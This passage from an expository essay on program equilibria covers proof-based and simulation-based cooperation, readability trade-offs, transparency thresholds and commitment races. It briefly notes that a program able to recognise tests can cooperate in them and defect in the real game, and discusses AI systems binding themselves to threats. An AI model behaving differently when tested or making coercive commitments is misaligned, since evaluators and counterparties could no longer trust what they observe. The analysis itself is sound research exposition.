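(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is never more than the $2 from always being fair. A single check would not be enough. The expected payoff would then be (1 − g)(2 + 4g), and being greedy a quarter of the time would earn $2.25.

Repeated checks are easy here because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone. But they can't rescue cooperation among the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no equilibrium of programs that use the others' code only by running it has all three pirates always cooperating. (They exclude programs that avoid punishment by running forever.)

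In the proof, a program's round number is the greatest depth its simulations reach. Let t be the largest round that pirate 1 reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects from that round on. The others can notice this only if they reach round t + 1 or later, so pirate 2 must reach round t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time to deter pirate 1. By the same argument, pirate 1 must reach round t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time to deter pirate 2 from defecting from round t + 1 on. This contradicts the choice of t.

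Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can make the pirates cooperate because every program can detect with certainty when another's text has changed. Simulation shows only samples of what a program does, but it treats two programs that behave identically the same way, even if their texts differ. Exactly which equilibria simulation can reach without shared randomness is an open question.

### Proving that the whole group cooperates

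A proof can establish what a program will always do without relying on samples. Barasz and colleagues prove that two differently written FairBots cooperate, and their argument extends to any number of players. Let E be the statement "every member of the group cooperates", and write □E for "E has a proof". Suppose each member's program cooperates if it can prove E, and otherwise defects.

1. Each program's code shows that if E has a proof, that program cooperates.
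2. Putting these facts together, if E has a proof, every program cooperates. In symbols, □E → E.
3. Löb's theorem says that when a system can prove □E → E, it can prove E.
4. Each program therefore finds a proof of E and cooperates.

If one member always defects, E is false and a sound proof system can't prove it, so the others defect too. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem extends the argument to programs with limited search budgets, if the budgets are large enough.

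The members don't need to use the same proof system. According to Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots with different proof systems cooperate if both systems can prove everything that some third system proves, and that third system can carry out the argument.

### A shorter route

*Modal fixpoint cooperation without Löb's theorem* gives a group version of its method, which avoids the self-referring sentence Ψ by using a slightly different program. Each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, that is, "if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". The post relies on a lemma by James Payor, which states that if a system can prove

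□(□x → x) → x,

then it can prove x. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) explains the lemma by calling a group "trustworthy" if □E → E holds, so that the group really does cooperate whenever it verifies that it will. With E in place of x, the proof takes six steps:

| Step | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E → (□E → E) | If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy. | True by logic alone |
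| 2 | □E → □(□E → E) | If the group verifies that everyone cooperates, it can verify that it is trustworthy. | Follows from step 1 |
| 3 | □(□E → E) → E | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, everyone cooperates. | This is how the programs work |
| 4 | □E → E | The group is trustworthy. | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□E → E) | The group can verify that it is trustworthy. | Step 4 has a proof |
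| 6 | E | Everyone cooperates. | Steps 3 and 5 |

In a group whose members use different proof systems, □E means that every member's system proves E.

In the comments on the post, a reader pointed out a possible problem, similar to DIMCID's. If a member could prove that E has no proof, it would have proved □E → E and would cooperate, even in a group that was bound to fail. Payor replied that this can't happen when proofs may be of any length, because the system can't prove that E has no proof at all, only that it has none up to a given length.

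That matters for programs with limited proof searches. Suppose a program's condition concerns only short proofs of E, but the program can search for very long ones. If one member always defects, the program could check every short string, establish that none of them proves E, and so cooperate with a defector. The length limit in the condition therefore has to be fairly close to the limit on the program's search. In the same comments, the post's author sketched a bounded version of the lemma but hadn't worked out the exact lengths.

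If proofs can have any length and the members share a proof system, the new program makes the same choices as the one that tries to prove E. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that the conditions in both theorems are equivalent to the conclusion that x has a proof. Payor's lemma makes the reasoning easier to follow and check, but it doesn't make any new groups cooperate.

### What does each method cost?

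*Modal fixpoint cooperation without Löb's theorem* puts its argument at about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. Neither argument gets longer as the group grows, but the programs also need a proof of how each member's code works, so a larger group adds more facts to prove but no new kind of reasoning. As with two players, members can avoid a slow search by trying a standard proof first.

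Simulation needs no search, but it takes more computation as ε falls. With 100 players and an ε of 1%, a program that stores its results runs about 9,900 simulations on average, because it reconstructs 99 rounds with 100 programs in each. If the programs don't share their results, each has to run its own simulations.

Filan points out that most of this work is repetitive, since two ε-grounded FairBots simulate each other many times before one of them cooperates. Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise the pattern in advance. Whichever program stops simulating first will cooperate, and every other program in the chain will copy it, so the answer is "cooperate" however long the chain is. This shortcut is a small proof about the programs, but the software only has to check for one familiar pattern, and it can fall back on ordinary simulation if it doesn't find it.

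### What if one member can't be read?

Suppose four of five programs are easy to analyse and the fifth is a large neural network. Even if the network would always contribute, the others probably can't prove it. They then can't prove that everyone contributes, so all four keep their units. Payor's lemma doesn't help, because step 3 needs a verified fact about every member.

The four could leave the network out and prove only that they themselves contribute. In the public goods game, if the network then keeps its unit, each of the four gets 2.4 and the network's owner gets 3.4. The owner would get 3 if the network contributed, so the owner profits from the network being unreadable. This is the free-rider problem from the previous section, except that the free rider doesn't have to refuse openly.

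Running the network doesn't require understanding it, which Cooper and colleagues give as a main advantage of simulation over proof. If the network chooses an action without simulating the other programs, they can run it any number of times. If it does simulate them, it has to do so in a way that lets the whole process finish. Cooper and colleagues prove that one program of a different design can safely join the group if, among other conditions, it doesn't simulate itself and it passes on the shared list with no more than a fixed number of entries removed.

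A program could also use both methods, looking for a proof first and then simulating the members it can't analyse. Filan finds this appealing, but warns that a more complicated program is harder for others to prove things about. Adding simulation to handle one difficult member could therefore make it harder for the other members to analyse the program.

A program could also accept evidence that falls short of proof. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that Löb's theorem fails in theories where a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. Payor's lemma uses weaker rules, requiring only that if the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable, and that it can draw conclusions from what is provable. The post describes a version of the lemma for probabilities, but *Payor's Lemma* (2026), a reference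 page, still treats such a version only as a possibility.

Even if the method works, a program in a large group would need strong evidence about every other member. If it is 99% sure of each of 20 others, and their failures are independent, it is only about 82% sure that all of them will cooperate.

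## When does being readable put a player at a disadvantage?

In the previous section, the owner of an unreadable neural network could profit by free riding. Players can also have defensive reasons to hide their code, since someone who reads it may be able to predict the program's next action or see that it gives in to demands. In some games, though, the player who reads the other's code loses by doing so.

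### Prediction

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 picks tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In ordinary play, both players choose at random with equal probability and get 0 on average. Suppose player 1 can read player 2's program, but player 2 can't read player 1's. If player 2's program uses no randomness, player 1 can run it, copy its choice and win every time. A more complicated program doesn't help player 2 as long as player 1 can still run it.

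A fair coin toss brings player 2's average payoff back to 0, but only if player 1 can't see the result. If player 1 sees it with probability q and otherwise has to guess, player 2 loses q on average. Player 1 can also exploit a biased coin. If the code picks heads 60% of the time, player 1 can always pick heads and win an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per game.

The coin toss also has to happen after player 1 reads the program. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A robot that draws its action from a private random number generator is safe even if the opponent knows its exact probabilities. But suppose the designer instead chooses at random between three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. The probabilities are the same, but an opponent who reads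 the chosen robot's code wins every time.

Even a partial leak can put a player at a disadvantage. Suppose the opponent learns only whether the robot is about to play scissors. The robot's best strategy is then to play rock a third of the time, paper two-thirds of the time, and scissors never. It still loses an average of 1/3 of a point per game.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves a general version of this for *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do, that player never ends up worse off than in ordinary play, and the other never ends up better off.

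### Yielding to demands

In Chicken, a program can suffer because of how it responds to other programs. Suppose a yielding program swerves against "always go straight" and also against its own copy. With the earlier payoffs, the choice between these two programs looks like this:

| | Player 2 submits "always straight" | Player 2 submits the yielding program |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 submits "always straight" | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
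| Player 1 submits the yielding program | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken, so the designers face the same problem as the drivers. If a designer thinks the other will submit the yielding program with probability y, "always straight" earns 5y on average and the yielding program earns 1 + 2y. "Always straight" is better when y is above 1/3. If both designers think y is above 1/3, they both submit "always straight" and the programs crash, just as two unconditional demands clash in the Scheduling Game.

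If one designer can submit first and the other can read the submission, the first designer gets 5, so both want to be first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could be dangerous for agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and not how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.

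In Kokotajlo's argument, an agent counts as first if it commits before it learns about the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. An agent that thinks for longer may work out what the other will demand, and then find that its best response is to yield. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully about which commitments are wise.

If two agents commit without knowing about each other, the result can be disastrous for both. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The two rules can support incompatible claims, as in the earlier example with the five-coin purse. Each system would then regard the other as a bully, and they would fight.

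The problem can arise even if both sides can eventually read each other's commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may commit to this demand before either learns that the other has done so.

One objection to the concern about commitment races is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight costly battles. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself much more easily than a person, by changing its code, and might give less weight to retaliation or its reputation. But Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a major problem.

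Under the earlier rule of accepting unfair terms only with some probability, a player gains nothing by making aggressive demands. This seems to remove the reason to race, but only for designers who take the rule into account. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that the other side may refuse to do so, for the same reason that you refuse to adapt to its demands.

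DiGiovanni makes a similar argument about *updateless* agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning about the other side's demands. Being updateless can save an agent from a hasty commitment. But if both agents ignore each other's demands, they are playing ordinary Chicken again, and may disagree about who will swerve. DiGiovanni still doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones.

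*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents avoid simulating each other until they have committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster.

Hiding the yielding program's code wouldn't fully protect its owner, because others may guess that it yields. An aggressive player in Chicken wants to be readable, because "always straight" works only if the other program can read it.

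### Being read as moving first

When only one player can read the other's program, the player whose program is read is in the same position as a first mover, whom economists call the *leader*. The other player is the *follower*. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives an example in which two firms choose how much to produce.

| | Follower produces a normal amount | Follower produces a small amount |
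|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a normal amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader produces a large amount | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

Being readable can help the leader at the expense of the follower who reads its program. If neither firm can see the other's choice, the leader does best to produce a normal amount, whatever the follower does. The follower then does the same, and each gets 6. If the follower can read the leader's program, the leader can submit "always produce a large amount". The follower's best reply is to produce a small amount, so the leader gets 7 and the follower gets 2.

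The leader can do even better by randomising. If it produces a large amount with a probability just over 2/3, the follower still does best to produce a small amount. The leader's expected payoff is then almost

⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 7 = 8.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, analysed leaders who can commit to choosing their actions with any probabilities. In almost all two-player games, such a leader has a single equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium of ordinary play. This is partly because the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have used in ordinary play. The follower's usual reply is still a best reply, so the leader loses nothing unless the follower has several equally good replies and picks one that is worse for the leader.

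This result would make readability harmless, but it has important conditions:

- The follower sees the leader's probabilities but not the random draw. In matching pennies, a leader whose draw is visible gets −1 instead of 0.
- The follower makes its best reply. A follower that has already committed to going straight in Chicken doesn't adapt to the leader.
- There are only two players. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more.
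- The leader can commit fully. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can only commit to choosing from certain sets of actions. Depending on the sets, such a leader can do worse than in ordinary play.

The follower must also see the commitment clearly. Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first-mover advantage. Suppose the follower in the example above misreads the leader's choice 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader produces a large amount, it will treat any sign of normal production as a misreading and still produce a small amount. The leader can then switch to normal production and get 10 instead of 7, so the only equilibrium without randomising is the ordinary one, in which each firm gets 6.

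However, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomised strategies. When the noise is small, his game always has another equilibrium close to the one without noise. In the example, the leader produces a large amount about 99.5% of the time. The follower produces a small amount if it sees large production. If it sees normal production, it produces a normal amount about 76% of the time. The leader's expected payoff is about 6.98, almost the full 7. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that almost all games with more players also have at least one outcome from the game without noise that approximately survives a little noise.

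A small cost of reading can have the same effect as noise. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay a little to see the leader's action, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were hidden. A follower who is already sure of the leader's choice has no reason to pay. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that real followers are rarely so sure. If they have any doubt that affects their best reply, seeing the leader's choice is worth something to them, and the leader can benefit from commitment again.

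### Paying to simulate another player

Reading a program usually takes effort, so a player has to decide whether the effort is worthwhile. In the main example from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice considers hiring a company's AI to manage her savings. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hires the AI | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
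| Alice declines | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she declines. Suppose she can pay 7 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she always did this, the company would always have the AI cooperate. But then she could save the 7 by trusting the AI without simulating it, which would tempt the company to make it defect.

In the new equilibrium, both players randomise. If the company makes the AI defect with probability d and simulation costs c, Alice's expected payoffs are

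hire blindly: 25(1 − d) − 100d
simulate first: 25(1 − d) − c.

These are equal when d = c/100, which is 7% here. Alice simulates 5/6 of the time and hires without simulating the other 1/6, so a defecting AI earns the company an average of 150/6 = 25, the same as a cooperating one. Alice's expected payoff is 16.25 and the company's is 25. The old equilibrium, in which she declines and both get 0, also remains. If the simulation cost c falls, the AI defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often.

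Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for all *generalised trust games*, in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. In these games, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly and ties don't complicate the simulator's best replies.

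Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two partners can each earn 100 from a joint project. Player 2 then protects the profits with a four-letter password. If player 1 guesses it, player 1 gets 200 and player 2 gets −10, but a wrong guess sends player 1 to jail. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so player 1 doesn't try. If player 1 can easily simulate player 2 and learn the password, player 2 refuses to start the project, and neither earns the 100.

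In the 2024 follow-up, Alice can learn how likely an AI is to cooperate but can't predict its random choices. The payoffs are slightly different, and she can also trust the AI partially, for example by using a more secure bank that charges more.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| No trust | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that partial trust isn't available. If the AI cooperates with probability k, full trust earns Alice 20k − 100(1 − k), which is positive when k is above 5/6. The AI's owner can therefore lower k almost to 5/6 and still keep the trust of anyone who simulates. But Alice then gains too little from trusting the AI to cover the cost of simulation, so she stops simulating and the players return to the outcome without trust.

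Partial trust gives Alice a better alternative. If k falls below 75/85, or about 88%, she prefers partial trust to full trust. Partial trust is worse for the AI's owner, so the owner lowers k only to 88%. At that level, Alice expects to gain about 5.9 from trusting the AI, which is more than the simulation cost of 2. In the resulting equilibrium, the owner submits this AI 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. Her expected payoff is about 3.4, and the owner's is about 17.2.

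This works only if the AI can't tell how much Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting, simulation that reveals only probabilities never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. But this kind of simulation has an advantage in the password game, because player 2 can generate a random password that player 1 can't predict.

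| Game | Reader predicts the exact action | Reader sees only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | The player who is read loses | No effect |
| Trust game | Both can gain | No gain |
| Trust game with partial trust | Both can gain | Both can gain |
| Password game | Both lose | The project can go ahead |

### Can a player hide its code without looking suspicious?

A player who would lose by being read could refuse to share its code. The cost depends on how others treat programs they can't read. DUPOC defects against them, so in the prisoner's dilemma, hiding reduces a player's payoff from 3 to 1. In matching pennies, hiding a program that uses no randomness raises its expected payoff from −1 to 0. If a player has to use one policy for both games, and a fraction m of its encounters are matching pennies, hiding pays when

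m × 1 > (1 − m) × 2,

which means that m is above 2/3. But the player could do better by sharing the program and hiding only its random numbers.

Hidden code is most suspicious when honest players have no reason to hide theirs. Kovařík and colleagues note that someone who wants to be trusted may make their AI easier to analyse, or help pay for the analysis, while an adversary may make it harder. In the trust game, Alice can therefore suspect a company that refuses to share its code. In the password game, even an honest player has something to protect, so secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intentions. Two institutions that resemble CUPOD also have an innocent reason for secrecy, because they may stop cooperating once they can read each other.

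A player can also benefit by refusing to read. In the example with the two firms, the follower gets 2 if it can read the leader's program and 6 if it can't. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that the follower is hurt by the leader's knowing that it has the information, not by the information itself. If the leader thinks there is at most a 2/3 chance that the follower can read its choice, producing a normal amount is still an equilibrium, and both firms get 6. Once the chance reaches 3/4, the leader produces a large amount in the only equilibrium without randomising.

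People seem to understand that refusing information can lead another player to cooperate more. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025) reports experiments in which pairs of participants knew they faced one of two games. Each participant could find out for free which game it was, and the other learned whether they had chosen to. Participants recognised the benefit of refusing the information, and they refused it about as theory predicts for rational players. The experiments are only indirect evidence about players that read each other's programs, because the information concerned the game and not the other player's strategy.

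A program can make such a refusal credible by revealing its own code to prove that it ignores everyone else's.

### A test for a new game

Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard in general to determine whether simulation that reveals only probabilities will help, but in a small game a few comparisons are often enough to tell. For example, suppose an inspector is deciding whether to check a factory. Checking costs 2, but catching a violation brings the inspector a fine of 3.

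| | Factory complies | Factory violates the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −2, 0 | 1, −8 |
| Inspector doesn't check | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |

To decide whether the inspector's program should be readable, go through these steps:

1. **Work out the payoff in ordinary play.** The inspector checks 1/5 of the time, the factory violates the rules 1/3 of the time, and the inspector expects −1.
2. **Suppose the other player can see the code and every random draw.** The factory would violate the rules whenever no check was coming. The inspector would do best to check every time, for a payoff of −2. This is worse than −1, so the random draws should stay hidden.
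3. **Suppose the other player sees only the probabilities.** If the inspector commits to checking slightly more than 1/5 of the time, the factory does best to comply, and the inspector expects about −0.4. This is better than −1, so the inspector should publish the probabilities.
4. **Suppose the other player makes an unconditional demand.** If the factory commits to always violating the rules, a program that makes its best reply will check every time, and the factory will get −8. The factory has no reason to make this commitment. In Chicken, by contrast, "always straight" gets 5 from a program that makes its best reply, so a readable program needs a rule for resisting.
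5. **Look for anything else in the code that others could use.** If the inspector's program contains the names of informants at the factory, they belong in a separate private file.

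## What should the designer of a shared mechanism let programs see and do?

The inspector in the last example could decide how much of its own program to reveal. The operator of a trading platform or online auction may decide this for all the players, and can also choose who runs the programs and whether one player's contract may refer to another's. These choices affect which outcomes the players can sustain, including some that the operator doesn't want.

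### What one program can learn about another

Programs often have only partial information about each other. A company may be able to test a rival's AI system without seeing its internals, or may know only which family of models the system belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues describe such cases with a *transparency map*. For each program the opponent might submit, the map specifies a belief, which gives a probability to every possible program.

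When player 2 submits program π₂, player 1's program receives a belief τ₁(π₂) about which program player 2 submitted. Under full transparency, this belief assigns probability 1 to π₂. If the belief is the same whatever player 2 submits, player 1's program learns nothing.

Each program then acts on its belief. For each possible opponent, the adapted version of DUPOC searches for a proof that the opponent would cooperate. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of *caution*.

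Suppose the program believes its opponent is DUPOC with probability 50%, "always cooperate" with probability 35% and "always defect" with probability 15%. The first two add up to 85%, so the program cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. If the opponent is actually "always defect", the less cautious program gets exploited. DUPOC can therefore be exploited when it has only partial information.

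### When does partial information change nothing?

Suppose a platform tells each program only the name of the other program's developer. A developer could then replace a program that cooperates with one that defects without anyone noticing. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program the player has submitted and whatever belief that program receives, the player can find another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player wants.

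If both players have undetectable deviations, programs that don't randomise can sustain only what the players could have sustained without reading each other. The proof is short:

1. Suppose π₁ and π₂ form a program equilibrium and play the actions a₁ and a₂.
2. Let x be player 1's best reply to a₂. By assumption, there is a program ρ that plays x when it receives the belief τ₁(π₂), and that looks the same as π₁ to player 2, so τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π₁).
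3. If player 1 submits ρ, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still plays a₂.
4. Player 1 can't gain by switching to ρ, because π₁ and π₂ are in equilibrium. So a₁ must do as well against a₂ as x does.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so a₁ and a₂ form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Conversely, the base game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria remain equilibria under any transparency map, as they do under full transparency.

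A designer can partly check the condition by counting. In a game with two actions, every group of programs that look alike must contain at least two programs, one for each action. Eight possible programs can form at most four such groups, so the opponent can receive at most four different beliefs. If the platform distinguishes more than four groups, some deviations become detectable.

Testing also cannot detect some deviations if a program can recognise the tests, because the program can cooperate in all of them and defect in the actual game.

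### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues tested cases between the two extremes in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The players chose from eight programs: "always cooperate", "always defect", DUPOC, CUPOD, and four programs that simulate how the opponent treats simple test programs. All eight had the same level of caution.

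The researchers used two kinds of signal. The first makes programs harder to tell apart if they behave alike against the other programs, and the second if their code is similar. For both, the *transparency level* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, a level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three.

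To find out which equilibrium players might reach, the researchers simulated a large population that starts with a random mixture of the eight programs. If program i has a share xᵢ of the population, its share changes at the rate

xᵢ × (average payoff of program i − average payoff of the population).

Programs that earn more than average therefore spread.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8 and with signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which this happened for each level of caution.

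| Caution | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs with a caution of 1, which require certainty, need full transparency because of how the signals are constructed. Below full transparency, every belief leaves some probability on each of the eight programs. A caution-1 program will then cooperate only if it would cooperate with all eight, and only "always cooperate" does that.

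Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above the threshold, but no simulated population ended in it. Below the threshold, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred with signals about behaviour, in three narrow ranges of transparency, where the populations kept cycling between programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

The exact thresholds depend on which programs are included, and the researchers tried other sets only at full transparency. In that setting, all 1,000 random starting populations of the original eight programs reached full cooperation. When the researchers added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one named target, 97.5% of starting populations did.

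The thresholds also depend on DUPOC's results against two of the simulating programs, which nobody has settled. Those results depend on the bounded consistency problem, and the figures above assume that the necessary proofs don't fit within the budget. If they do fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. For more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and return at higher levels. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to make advanced language models cooperate more too, but these experiments used only small programs.

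### Cooperation through leaks

Players may also cooperate without submitting a readable program if they think others might find out about a change of plan. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call such players *translucent*. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a reward of r, and being sued costs p. Each firm's board discusses the decision in private, but the decision leaks with probability ε.

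Suppose each firm expects the other to sue only if it learns that it is about to be sued. Suing then has an expected payoff of r − εp, compared with 0 for holding back. If the reward r is 1, the penalty p is 20 and the probability ε of a leak is 10%, suing yields −1 on average, so neither firm sues. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

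Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, applied the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Suppose a player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability β, and would notice a planned defection with probability α and defect in response. Cooperating has an expected payoff of βb − c, and defecting has an expected payoff of (1 − α)βb. Cooperation is therefore better when

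αβb > c.

The payoffs in the experiment above correspond to b = 3 and c = 1. A player who is sure that the other intends to cooperate should therefore cooperate if the chance of detection is above 1/3.

Players are translucent if they believe that others will notice and respond to a change of plan, even if that belief is wrong. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where nobody can detect such a change. They suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. An operator who hides players' programs from each other may therefore not change how the players behave until they believe the programs are hidden.

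### Letting a third party run the programs

The operator can also run all the programs and show them how they would act together, but one simulation isn't enough. Suppose the operator simulates the prisoner's dilemma once, shows the result to the real programs, and then has them act. Only the real programs have seen a simulation, so each program can tell whether it is real. A real program has no reason to cooperate, since no other program will respond to its action.

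Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, solve this by letting the simulated programs see simulations too. Their device works like this:

```
to play one level:
    with probability p: first play another level in simulation
    otherwise: start with an empty history
    show the history so far to every program
    record their actions and add them to the history

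the actions at the outermost level are the real ones
```

If p is 0.99, the device runs 99 simulations on average before the real encounter. A program that has seen 40 simulations can't tell whether it is in the real encounter or in another simulation that later programs will see. Based on the history alone, the probability that its encounter is real is 1 − p, or 0.01.

Suppose both programs cooperate unless either of them has defected in a simulation. With the experiment's payoffs, a program that defects gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, both real programs respond by defecting and get 0. If p is the probability that it is simulated, defecting has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p), which is less than the 2 from cooperating when p is above 1/3. The threshold is the same for leaks because in both cases p is the probability that the other player can still respond.

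Kovarik and colleagues prove that the device makes any game equivalent to a repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies.

With the device, players don't have to write programs that simulate each other or make sure that the simulations end. They also don't have to show each other their code, because the other programs see only simulated actions. Cooper and colleagues get a similar result without an operator, but their programs must all read the same random numbers, while the device lets each program use its own. In matching pennies, a program that tosses a new coin at each level still gets 0 on average, even though the other program has seen many of its earlier tosses.

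The device depends on programs being unable to tell whether they are in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues give an example in which this is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob are each willing to give a large sum to a charity if the other does too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Alice and Bob each submit a program that reads a list of simulated donations and outputs an amount, and Cecile runs the device and pays the final amounts. The programs have no other contact with the world, so they can't recognise a simulation unless Cecile's computer has a security flaw. If the programs had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's own bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banks' systems to simulate them.

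A known, fixed limit on the number of simulations also leads programs to defect. If the device never runs more than three, a program that has seen three must be running for real, so it defects. A program that has seen two can't gain by cooperating, because the next program will defect anyway. By the same reasoning, programs that have seen one or none defect too.

The outcomes can still be unfair. For instance, one program could demand to exploit the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues think the device would usually help in practice, because each player would have to agree to use it and would do so only if they expected to gain.

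### Contracts that refer to other contracts

A designer might instead let players sign contracts that refer to each other's contracts. Economists call a version of this problem *competing mechanisms*. A mechanism is a rule, such as a seller's pricing rule, that turns people's messages into an outcome. Mechanisms compete when several sellers each post their own.

The contracts of Peters and Szentes, described in the first section, can refer to one another. Every contract is a finite text, so it can have a number that other contracts use to identify it. A seller's contract can therefore reward the contracts it specifies and punish any other. As with the text-comparing program, this lets the sellers sustain almost any outcome.

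Forbidding such references may not help much. In 2010, the economist Takuro Yamashita showed that sellers can achieve much the same through their customers, if there are at least three. Suppose two sellers have three customers, who can see both sellers' rules. Each seller promises to charge whatever price at least two customers report. All three report 100, and no customer can lower the price alone, because the other two reports still agree. If one seller drops the rule and charges 99, the customers report 2 to the other seller, and the one who charged 99 sells nothing.

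The sellers' rules don't mention each other, but the customers' reports connect them. There must be at least three customers because, with only two, a seller couldn't tell which report to follow if they disagreed. The arrangement is fragile, since any two customers could get a lower price by changing their reports together.

### What can a player gain by committing first?

On a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, players can use smart contracts to make commitments even if the game's designer didn't plan for it. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for a player to rule out some of their own later moves. The players commit in order, but an earlier contract can specify how it will respond to later ones.

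*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives a small example. Player 2 has a coin worth 1 and can keep it or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then set off a bomb that would be disastrous for both. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 wouldn't set off the bomb. If player 1 can first submit a contract that sets off the bomb unless player 2 hands over the coin, player 2 does better by handing it over.

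Player 2 could also submit a contract, promising to keep the coin whatever happens. This works if player 2's contract comes first, but if player 1's does, player 1 can use it to threaten to set off the bomb if player 2 makes that promise. The order may depend on the blockchain rather than on anything the players do.

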